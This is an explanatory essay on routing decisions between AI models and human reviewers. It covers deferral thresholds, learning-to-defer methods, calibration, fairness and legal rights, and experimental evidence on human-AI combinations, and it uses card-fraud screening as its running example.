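# Routing decisions between people and AI models: allocation, capacity, redundancy, fallback and shocks

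## What it means to divide decisions between people and a model

Many organisations let an AI model make most of their routine decisions and send the rest to people. Banks screen payments this way, and online platforms screen posts. The routing rule determines whether the model or a person decides each case. Deferring a case (organisations often say "escalating") means sending it from the model to a person. A reviewer is a person who decides deferred cases or checks the model's decisions. How well such a system works depends on the model's accuracy, the number of reviewers on shift, and what happens to cases that no reviewer reaches in time.

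For example, when a customer pays by card in an online shop, a model uses the amount, card, device and delivery address to produce a fraud score. The score gives both an answer and a confidence level, because scores near either end of the scale indicate high confidence and scores in the middle indicate low confidence. Routing rules then determine whether the payment is allowed, blocked or sent for review. Stripe, a payments company, checks allow rules first, then block rules, then review rules, and stops at the first match. So if a shop allows every payment under 10 dollars, those payments don't go to its reviewers, whatever their score.

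A doubtful payment goes to a reviewer or gets a default action, which stands if no person decides. At Stripe, a payment that matches a review rule goes through before it joins the review queue, and *Transaction risk prevention*, a Stripe help page for shops, gives "allow" as the default for payments of elevated risk. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a different arrangement that banks can use, in which the customer gets an alert first and a specialist investigates if the customer does not respond. Finally, the system records the decision and, perhaps weeks later, whether the cardholder disputed the payment, but this record never shows whether a blocked payment was fraud.

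### Four arrangements

The same stream of payments allows at least four divisions of labour:

1. The model decides and defers some cases. It approves or blocks most payments by itself, and reviewers decide the doubtful ones.
2. The model advises and a person decides every case. An analyst sees each payment together with its score and makes the call.
3. The model acts and a person may intervene. Payments succeed or fail on the model's decision while a supervisor watches, able to reverse a decision or switch the model off.
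4. A person decides and the model checks. An analyst releases a payment, and the model flags the release if it looks like a mistake.

Real systems mix these arrangements. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that deferral is common because people can handle only a limited amount of work, so a model screens every case and experts see only the ones it flags. Some of those systems also show the expert the model's score, so the expert receives advice along with the deferred case. In *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset of fraud alerts and analysts' verdicts on them, Alves (2023) notes that research on deferral often overlooks the limits on human capacity.

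"Human in the loop" usually means that a case cannot finish without a person's action. This is true of every case if the model only advises, but only of the deferred cases if the model decides the rest. "Human on the loop" usually means that the model acts while a person watches and can stop it. In debates about autonomous weapons, for example, a person in the loop must start an attack, while a person on the loop may abort one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of supervisory jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do, and being on the loop can be like this when little goes wrong. People use these terms loosely. Machine-learning engineers also say "human in the loop" when people label examples to train a model, and there is no settled term for a model that checks a person. The loose usage is most harmful with deferral,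 because a company that defers 8% of its cases can truthfully advertise a human in the loop even though no person looks at the other 92%.

At such a company, the model might handle 1,000 cases an hour with a deferral rate (the share of all cases that the routing rule sends to people) of 8%. Ten reviewers would then receive 80 cases an hour, or eight each, so they could keep up only if a case took less than seven and a half minutes on average. If the average were six minutes, the team could decide 100 cases an hour. Arriving cases would then take up 80% of the reviewers' capacity, a share known as their utilisation.

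The company is invented, but its figures are plausible. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* tests screening models that flag 5% or 15% of legitimate cases, and the company's 8% lies between the two. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of fraud on instant payments, uses a median of six minutes for an analyst's case and a baseline team at 80% utilisation. The six minutes are an assumption there too, because no public source was available. With *PixSim*'s spread of handling times, a median of six minutes implies an average of about 7.2, and at that average ten reviewers facing 80 cases an hour would be busy 96% of the time.

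### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before there were AI models to divide it with. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that contained a short list of what each does better. The list has 11 statements, given here in shortened form from de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*:

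| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
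| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Fitts and his co-authors restricted their comparison to the machines of their day and added that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Reading the list literally, as a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, ignores those limits. Their caution was justified, because the list puts inductive reasoning in the human column, and a fraud model reasons inductively when it generalises from past payments to new ones.

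The 1951 report also sketched four roles that people might have in future air traffic control. In the first, control was fully automatic. In the second, people monitored automatic control, an arrangement now called human on the loop. In the third, people handled critical functions and semi-automatic machinery handled the rest. In the fourth, people kept primary control and machines prepared the data, much as a model advises an analyst. The third role is closest to deferral, but Fitts's group assigned whole functions to people, whereas a routing rule assigns single cases.

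*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation instead of two columns, because an operator and a computer share the controls of a remotely controlled undersea vehicle. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries the action out unless the person stops it in time, and at level 10 it decides and acts without consulting anyone. The step from 5 to 6 changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a model chooses to approve payments while the fraud analyst is at lunch, the payments wait at level 5 and go through at level 6.

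Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single level of automation for a whole task with a separate level for each stage of information processing. The designer sets the level for each of four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out). In the card example, the machine gathers the data and computes the score for every payment, so the first two stages are highly automated throughout. At the decision stage, the model decides 920 of the 1,000 payments in an hour alone and leaves 80 to people, so the level of automation varies from payment to payment. Well before fraud models, researchers called this dynamic allocation, meaning that a task can go to either a person or a machine depending on circumstances. The approaches that de Winter and Dodou list include queueing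 models from the late 1970s, and a routing rule backed by a team of reviewers descends from those models.

### The objection that automation changes the work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected dividing work by levels of automation or by lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). They argued that both methods assume a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods held that the real effects are qualitative, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

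To illustrate the objection with the running example, suppose that people used to decide all 1,000 cases at an average of two minutes each, which took about 33 people. A manager who expects the model to remove 92% of the work will keep three of them. But the remaining cases are the hard ones, and at six minutes each they need eight people working without a pause. A careful planner could avoid this mistake by timing the hard cases beforehand, so it is not an argument against allocation itself. If Dekker and Woods are right, there is a more serious problem, because the reviewers themselves change. People who now see only doubtful payments may forget what ordinary ones look like, or come to rely on the score, and timings taken before the change would then no longer predict how they work.

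Others have made the same argument, and Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already warned that automating industrial processes can increase the problems with human operators. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) make the sharpest criticism of levels in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They point out that it is not always clear which of two actions is "higher" on the scale, and that levels encourage designers to see activity as sequential when much of it happens at once. They could also cite a US Defense Science Board task force, which had advised the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of levels. Woods is a co-author, so the paper is more a longer statement of the 2002 position than independent confirmation of it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further, arguing that human variability, which lists like Fitts's treat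 as a defect, fills the gaps between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. Much of this criticism comes from people close to resilience engineering, the study of how organisations keep working when events exceed what they planned for.

Defenders answer that somebody still has to decide what to automate. De Winter and Dodou grant that theories of human–machine teamwork identify useful variables, but complain that these theories are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function. They also think the critics have misread the 1951 report, which warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control and urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they fail. Fitts himself, however, called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Parasuraman and colleagues, whose approach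 Dekker and Woods oppose, acknowledge in their abstract that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. They took this as a reason to choose levels of automation with care.

The experimental evidence partly supports both sides. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that when the machine took over the selection of options, operators had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation, although performance improved only slightly. This supports people who design with levels of automation. But when person and machine generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone, which a list of their separate strengths would not have predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber some years later, welcomed his suggestion that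 models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where predictions often don't match real-life observations.

For routing systems, the dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. A routing rule has to specify "who does what" for each case, and advice to make people and machines get along does not help a designer set the threshold. The critics do seem right about the rule's inputs. A reviewer's speed and accuracy depend on which cases the rule sends and how many, so a designer who measures them once and treats them as constants is likely to go wrong. Recent design work has adopted some of this criticism. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) treats allocation as a search among trade-offs and cites Dekker and Woods on the need to go beyond "who does what".

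### Reliability as correct decisions in time

A decision system's reliability is better defined as the share of all cases that get a correct decision in time than as accuracy alone. A reviewer who correctly identifies a fraud after the goods have shipped has not prevented it. At the end of a simulation, *PixSim* counts an unresolved alert as expired if its window has passed, which comes close to this definition.

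The definition fits in one line. Let *d* be the deferral rate, *m* the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, *h* the reviewers' accuracy, *t* the share of deferred cases that reviewers decide in time, and *b* the share of the remaining deferred cases in which the default happens to be right. Then

reliability = (1 − *d*) × *m* + *d* × [*t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *b*]

Suppose the model is right on 95% of the 920 cases it decides and reviewers are right on 90% of the 80 sent to them. If every review is on time, the system makes 874 + 72 = 946 correct decisions out of 1,000. If half the reviews come too late, a default applies to those 40 payments. If the default is to approve, which is right for 60% of them, it makes 24 correct decisions and reviewers make 36, for a total of 934. If the default is to block, it is right only 16 times and the total falls to 926. The model and the reviewers are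 as accurate as before, and an audit of only the completed reviews would still show 90% accuracy.

A single figure for reviewers' accuracy is a simplification. *PixSim*'s analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent payments they see when a thief has taken over the account, but only 55% when a fraudster has talked the victim into paying. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is plausible: a stolen account leaves traces in the device data, while deceived customers authorise the payment themselves. The formula also counts every error equally. No bank would do this, because missing a fraud and offending a customer cost different amounts.

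## How the routing rule decides who gets a case

Before anyone knows the right answers, a routing rule has to pick out the cases a person should decide. The oldest method uses only the model's confidence. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system (a program that assigns each input, such as a scanned letter, to a class) that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a correct answer has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1 and a rejection has a penalty of *c*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, choosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should reject whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*.

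In the card-payment example, suppose a wrong decision costs $100 and a review costs $4, which is six minutes of an analyst's time at $40 an hour. Then *c* is 0.04, and the model should decide a payment only if it is at least 96% confident. With two possible answers, the model's confidence can't fall below 50%, so a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the error rate even when the right answers are unknown. If lowering the threshold from 0.96 to 0.95 makes the model keep ten more payments an hour, it has a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong on each, so errors rise by a little under 0.5 an hour. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate, but only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors,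 and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For a fraud model, that would mean one threshold for approving and another for blocking.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's rule puts the same price on every rejection, whoever picks up the case and however well they handle it. A fraud analyst is sometimes wrong too, and more often on some payments than on others. Let *m* now be the probability that the model is right on one particular case and *h* the probability that the reviewer is right on it. If an error costs *E* and a review costs *R*, letting the model decide has an expected cost of *E* × (1 − *m*), and deferring has an expected cost of *E* × (1 − *h*) + *R*. Deferring is cheaper when

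*E* × (*h* − *m*) > *R*

With *E* = $100 and *R* = $4, the reviewer has to be more than four percentage points likelier to be right than the model. Three payments show how this works:

| Payment | Model right | Reviewer right | Cost if the model decides | Cost if a reviewer decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular purchase | 0.97 | 0.95 | $3 | $9 | Keep |
| Suspected account takeover | 0.80 | 0.90 | $20 | $14 | Defer |
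| Suspected scam | 0.60 | 0.62 | $40 | $42 | Keep |

The suspected scam is the case that a rule based on confidence alone misroutes. The model's confidence is 0.60, far below Chow's threshold of 0.96, so Chow's rule sends the payment to a person. But the person would hardly do better, and the company would spend $4 to avoid $2 of expected errors. Low confidence means a case is hard for the model, and whatever makes it hard for the model often makes it hard for the reviewer too, as with payments that a deceived customer has authorised.

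Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give a medical version in *Predict Responsibly*. A model for detecting melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment and passes them to a doctor, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them. It may then be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. They also proved that a fixed penalty for deferring gives the same result as comparing the two decision-makers if the person's expected loss is the same on every case. If the analysts were right on 90% of payments of every kind, the company could go on using Chow's rule, provided it included the analysts' errors in the penalty. A deferral would then cost $4 for the review plus $10 for expected errors, and the threshold would drop from 0.96 to 0.86.

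The meaning of "Chow's rule" has shifted since. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the comparative rule, which it states for any measure of loss. Readers who see the name in a recent paper therefore have to check whether the formula includes the reviewer's accuracy.

A company with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to set the number of deferrals instead of the price of a review. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an algorithm that sends people the cases where human loss minus model loss is lowest, until it reaches that number. In the running example, those would be the 80 payments an hour on which a reviewer helps most. The algorithm is optimal on a set of past cases where everyone's errors are known, but the paper shows that the best rule may be different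 for new cases, where the company has to estimate both losses. Capacity also affects *R*, because a review that lengthens a busy queue costs more than the reviewer's time. The section on reserve capacity calculates that extra cost, called the congestion price.

### Stakes and reversibility

In the rule, *E* represents the stakes of a decision. On the suspected takeover, the reviewer's advantage is ten percentage points, so a review pays for itself once an error costs more than $40. On the suspected scam, the advantage is two points and the break-even is $200. If that payment were $500 instead of $100, it would go to a reviewer, even with no change in anyone's accuracy. No sum is large enough to justify reviewing the regular purchase, because the reviewer is less accurate than the model and higher stakes only make the reviewer's extra errors more expensive. Higher stakes therefore favor a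 review only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model, and the advantage required shrinks as the stakes rise.

Reversibility also changes *E*, since an error that someone can undo costs less than one that is final. It usually affects one kind of error more than the other, so each kind needs its own cost. For example, suppose a $100 payment has a 20% chance of being fraud. Blocking a legitimate payment costs $10 in annoyance and lost sales, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full $100. Approving then has an expected cost of $20 and blocking $8, so the model should block if it decides alone. An analyst who gets one in ten wrong, on both frauds and legitimate payments, has an expected error cost of $2.80, or $6.80 including the $4 review. This is less than $8, so the payment goes to the analyst.

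Now suppose that the payment is just as suspicious and the analyst just as good, but the bank can recall fraudulent payments and recover $80 of the $100 on average. The model should now approve the payment if it decides the case, at an expected cost of $4. The analyst's errors would cost only $1.20, but the review brings the total to $5.20, so the model should keep the case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows for all of this in its general formulation. The loss from the model's decision depends on the case, the truth and the model's answer. The loss from deferring depends on the same things, with the person's answer in place of the model's, and can include a penalty for the person's time that varies from case to case.

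### Learning the rule from past decisions

The formula requires *m* and *h* for each new case, but their values are unknown. "Learning to defer" methods learn from past cases which decision-maker to use. The record of each past case must include the information the model had, the correct answer and the person's verdict.

Madras and colleagues train a model that can either predict or output PASS, in which case an outside decision-maker takes over. The training loss is the loss of whoever ends up deciding:

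loss = sum over all cases of (1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss)

where *s* is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it predicts. In ordinary training every case counts towards the model's loss. Here a case that goes to the person counts only through the person's mistakes. Because a yes-or-no choice gives a training algorithm nothing to adjust gradually, Madras and colleagues let the system output a probability of passing and train on a smoothed version of the choice. In use, the system defers when the probability is above one half.

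Mozannar and Sontag start from the simplest count of mistakes:

system loss = P(model keeps the case and is wrong) + P(person gets the case and is wrong)

The best rule for this loss is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the comparative rule with free reviews. Training a model directly on this loss is impractical. A neural network learns through small changes to its parameters that reduce the loss, but most small changes don't alter any decision, so the number of mistakes stays flat and then jumps.

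The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the real one during training. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A fraud model would have three outputs instead of two (legitimate, fraud and defer), with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training case, the surrogate is

−log *p*(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log *p*(defer)

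If the analyst got the payment wrong, only the first term counts, and training raises the probability of the correct answer. If the analyst got it right, training pulls towards both the correct answer and "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's output settles at its true probability divided by 1 + *h*, and the "defer" output settles at *h* divided by 1 + *h*. For the suspected takeover, with 0.80 for the likelier answer and 0.90 for the analyst, the outputs are 0.42 for the likelier answer, 0.11 for the other and 0.47 for "defer", so the payment goes to the analyst. The suspected scam also goes to the analyst, by 0.38 to 0.37, because this version leaves out the charge for the review, which a company that pays for reviews has to put back in.

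A surrogate loss is "consistent" if any function that minimises it, among all possible functions, also minimises the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that a multi-class version of the loss from Madras and colleagues is not. In one experiment, they implemented this competing method themselves, and the trained system never deferred to the person because the model's loss on the training data fell to zero while the person's stayed the same.

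Consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it concerns the best of all possible functions, while a real system searches a limited family of models using a limited number of examples. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, still lists this as a fundamental open problem, since a consistent surrogate can lead to a poor solution when no available model fits the ideal rule.

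### Training together or adding a rule afterwards

A company can train the model and the rule together, or it can add a rule to a finished model. The argument for joint training is that a model with limited capacity should use it on the cases people decide badly. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, where the person decides the larger group perfectly and the model can only draw a straight line through the data. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither, while one trained with the rule can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one.

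In 200 simulated versions of this problem, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training a model first and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's. This gain depended on a setting that made the model ignore training cases the person had got right, and without it the two approaches were equally accurate. Joint training also does better when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate one 62.3%. When classifying tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, with a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on some tweets, the joint method reached 92.9% and the separate one 92.4%. Mozannar and Sontag concluded that both were close to the best possible result.

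Comparing accuracy alone can overstate the benefit of joint training, because it leaves out the cost of human reviews. In another of their experiments, the simulated person gave answers drawn from real crowdworkers' labels for the CIFAR-10 images. The best joint method was 96.3% accurate and the separate method 95.1%, but the joint method sent 48% of the images to the person and the separate one 21%. At the running example's prices, the joint method would avoid 12 errors per 1,000 cases, worth $1,200, but would need about 278 more reviews, costing $1,112, which would cancel most of the gain. Neither method was optimised for those prices, so this doesn't show that joint training is a poor use of money.

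Practical considerations favour adding the routing rule after the model is trained. Soen and colleagues point out that retraining a modern pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive, and a company that rents a language model from a vendor may not be able to retrain it at all. Adding a rule afterwards can be as simple as choosing two cut-offs on the model's score and sending every case between them to a person. More elaborate rules estimate which cases the person will handle better than the model. Soen and colleagues propose a method based on two hypothetical reweighted versions of the data, one giving more weight to cases the model handles well and the other to cases the person handles well. A case goes to the person if it is sufficiently more typical of the person's version. The basic form of this method reproduces the comparative rule exactly. In their experiments, a variant was competitive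 with existing methods and more robust when they corrupted the data, and a user could change the deferral rate without retraining.

Joint training can also leave a model bad at the cases it has learned to leave to people. Accuracy tables don't show this weakness, but it matters when no people are available. As a partial remedy, Madras and colleagues suggest stopping the deferral decision from influencing how the model learns, so that it remains a good predictor on its own. This seems a sensible default for a company that expects its reviewers to be absent or overwhelmed at times, even at some loss of accuracy on ordinary days.

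### Several reviewers and missing verdicts

With several reviewers, the rule has to decide whether a person gets a case and, if so, which one. The comparative rule extends easily to this setting. It estimates *h* for each reviewer and picks the reviewer or model with the lowest estimated loss. Getting the data is harder, because standard methods need every reviewer's verdict on every training case, and fraud teams, for example, don't have ten analysts judge each payment.

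Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate the missing verdicts using expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that repeatedly alternates between two steps. In the first step, the system uses its current model of each reviewer to estimate probabilities for the verdicts that reviewer never gave, and works out which decision-maker best explains the correct answer in each case. In the second, it updates the reviewer models, the AI model and the routing rule as if those estimates were data. If an analyst has judged 300 payments out of 1,000, the other 700 still contribute to these updates, though less than they would with real verdicts, because the system is guessing what the analyst would have decided.

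Without further constraints, such a rule tends to pile work on the best person. *Probablistic learning to defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro's slides for the same work, gives an example in which three experts were right on 87%, 91% and 99% of a set of medical images, and the rule sent every image to the 99% expert. Their method can also cap each person's share, which the section on reserve capacity covers. The method assumes that people's performance never changes. The slides list this assumption as a limitation, and it was also the main complaint of the critics of function allocation.

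New reviewers pose a problem because a routing rule trained on last year's team has no information about them. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a model to predict where a person will go wrong by comparing a small sample of their past decisions with the correct answers. With as few as 20 labelled examples per person, the model generates a full set of artificial verdicts for training the routing rule, and they report that accuracy quickly approaches that of a rule trained on complete verdicts. However, their ten experts were simulated, and on the ten-class datasets each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. Twenty examples can reveal a pattern this clear, but it would take far more to show that an analyst is slightly weaker on foreign cards late in a shift.

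*No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) proposes a way to route cases without training a rule. It builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The method works with any model and any group of experts. Whatever the method, a live system worsens the data problem because it collects people's verdicts only on the cases it defers to them.

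### How far to trust a confidence figure

All these rules depend on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated, for a given way of grouping cases, if its confidence equals the average probability within each group. The choice of grouping matters because a model that reported 90% confidence on every payment and was right on 90% of them would be perfectly calibrated over all payments as a single group, but its confidence scores would be useless for choosing which payments to defer.

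The same holds for estimates of the reviewer. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a routing rule of this kind makes the best choices only if its groups are fine enough to separate cases the reviewer handles better from cases the model handles better. The more specialised the reviewer's skill, the finer the groups have to be. If the rule could predict the reviewer's every judgment, the reviewer would be unnecessary.

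A routing rule often can't choose well because it can't have the information it needs. Suppose that on a certain kind of payment the model is right 80% of the time. The analyst phones the customer, and is right 95% of the time if the customer answers and 60% if not. Half of customers answer, so the analyst's average is 77.5% and the rule gives every payment to the model. But for customers who would answer, the analyst is 15 points better than the model. More training data of the same kind would not help, because nothing in the payment record shows who will answer the phone. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes which of the two is the better choice. That is a problem for deferral, because one of the main reasons to ask a person is that they know something the model doesn't.

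A fraud model outputs a probability, but a language model that reads a customer's complaint and drafts a decision outputs text. Getting a confidence figure from the language model therefore takes some work, and companies can do it in several ways.

A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single word, such as "refund" or "refuse", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence score. This works less well for longer answers, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same decision. A high probability for a word also doesn't necessarily mean the decision is likely to be right, because the model's basic training is to predict text, and later training to follow instructions changes the probabilities again. Some vendors don't release token probabilities.

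Stated confidence is simpler. The company asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%". This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. But the figure is generated text, and answers given with "90%" confidence may not be right nine times out of ten.

The company can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers recommend a refund, the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten model calls instead of one, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same. The score also measures only consistency, so a model that has misread the refund policy can give the same wrong answer all ten times and score 1.0.

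A company should not put any of these figures into the comparative rule uncorrected. It can check them against past complaints whose correct outcome it knows. If the model stated 90% confidence on 200 of these and was right on 150, the value of *m* for such cases is 0.75. If a reviewer is right on 88% of them, the rule leaves such cases with the model when *m* is the raw 0.90, but sends them to the reviewer when *m* is corrected to 0.75, because the reviewer's advantage is then 13 points and the break-even is four. The check has to use the company's own kind of case, since a model can be well calibrated on quiz questions and badly calibrated on refund disputes.

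Correcting the figures this way adds no information to the signal. If higher stated confidence still means a higher chance of being right, the cases stay in the same order, so a rule that defers the least confident 8% would pick the same ones as before. That rule needs a signal that ranks cases well, but a rule that compares the model with a person also needs the figures to be accurate.

Language models make routing harder because the decision to defer can come partway through an answer. Montreuil is working on routing token by token, on the grounds that early tokens often have low confidence and the uncertainty grows as later tokens build on them. The fallback in that work is a larger language model, which can take over mid-sentence, whereas a person would probably need to start again from the complaint.

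### Deferring for reasons other than accuracy

A rule that minimises errors can still be unfair. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the combined system deferred by comparing confidence scores, its gap was 0.449, about twice the model's own. With a simulated reviewer who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined gap fell to 0.151. So checking the model and the reviewers separately for bias doesn't show that the combination is fair. Madras and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the training loss of the whole system, and argue that a less biased model should defer less often on a group that the reviewer treats badly.

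People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons that have little to do with how errors are distributed. Someone refused a loan may want a decision-maker who can give reasons and be accountable for them, or a chance to explain circumstances the form didn't cover. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes some of this a legal requirement. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has a right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

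The company can put such reasons into a routing rule in two ways. It can send a whole category of cases to people without any comparison, or it can add a value *V* for a human decision, so that deferring is worthwhile when *E* × (*h* − *m*) + *V* > *R*. For the regular purchase, where the reviewer is two points less accurate, *V* would have to exceed $6. Many people will object to putting a dollar value on a right, and for legal rights the fixed category is clearly correct. But those who insist on a human decision should know that sending 1,000 regular purchases to reviewers would cost $4,000 in reviews and cause 20 additional errors.

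The stronger objection is that the human may decide in name only. An analyst with a few minutes per case, the model's recommendation on the screen and a manager who questions every departure from it can sign a decision without really making it. The customer can then blame the analyst for a result that the analyst did not really judge and had little power to change. Meaningful accountability requires that the reviewer has the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is weak evidence of whether they exercise judgment, since a low rate could mean deference or simply a good model. A better test is to slip in cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong and see how many the reviewers catch.

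The right to be heard fits even less well with routing by confidence. The comparative rule sends reviewers the cases where they are likely to be more accurate than the model, which may not be the cases where the person affected has something to say. A confident refusal based on an outdated address would never reach a reviewer. An appeal route handles this better, because the person affected can send the case to a reviewer, who reads or listens to what they have to add and can reverse the decision. It misses people who don't know they can appeal, or who give up. Appeals also have to fit within the same 100 cases an hour as the cases sent by the routing rule.

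## Whether routing beats a person or a model working alone

The comparative rule gives each case to whoever is likelier to be right, so with perfect estimates the combination would be at least as accurate as the model or the reviewers alone. Real estimates are imperfect, and many organisations show people the model's advice instead of routing cases. Whether such a combination counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish "human augmentation", where people do better with the model than without it, from "human–AI synergy", where the combination does better than both the people alone and the model alone.

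Augmentation, where people with a model do better than people alone, is easy to achieve if the model is accurate. People can get it by always following the model's advice, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, but then it is unclear why the people are needed, apart from legal and ethical reasons. A company deciding whether its reviewers improve on the model needs evidence of synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

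Combining a person and a model can beat the better of the two only if they make different errors and there is some way to tell whose answer to trust. Suppose a company has a model and an analyst both judge the same 1,000 payments. Both are right on 800, only the model is right on 100, only the analyst is right on 50, and both are wrong on the other 50. The model alone gets 900 right and the analyst 850. Choosing the right answer every time they disagree would give 950, but tossing a coin over the 150 disagreements would give 875 on average, which is worse than using the model alone. To beat the model, the company has to settle more than 100 of the 150 disagreements correctly. If the analyst were wrong on every payment that the model got wrong, even perfect choices between them couldn't give more than 900.

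Routing is harder, because the rule must choose before the reviewer has answered. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that routing can beat the better decision-maker only if the other one is better on some recognisable kind of case. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether such cases exist. In the paper's example, one language model answers 47% of multiple-choice questions correctly and another 32%, but the weaker one does better on college chemistry. The most routing can add is the share of such cases times the average advantage on them. If reviewers beat the model by ten percentage points on 8% of payments, perfect routing adds eight correct decisions per 1,000.

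### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
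| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people beat the model | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the model beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the studies found augmentation but no synergy. People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks, as a fraud analyst does, and produced something open-ended in creation tasks, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

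Three of the experiments, which shared a design and an AI accuracy of 73%, show how much the relative skill of people and model mattered. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the model's help, which was still worse than the model alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. This hypothesis would explain why the combination's accuracy doesn't always fall between that of people alone and that of the model alone.

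The meta-analysis offers limited evidence about routing because, in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the model's input. Its average therefore mostly describes the effect of giving people advice on every case. Only three experiments divided subtasks between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing subtasks this way helps or hurts.

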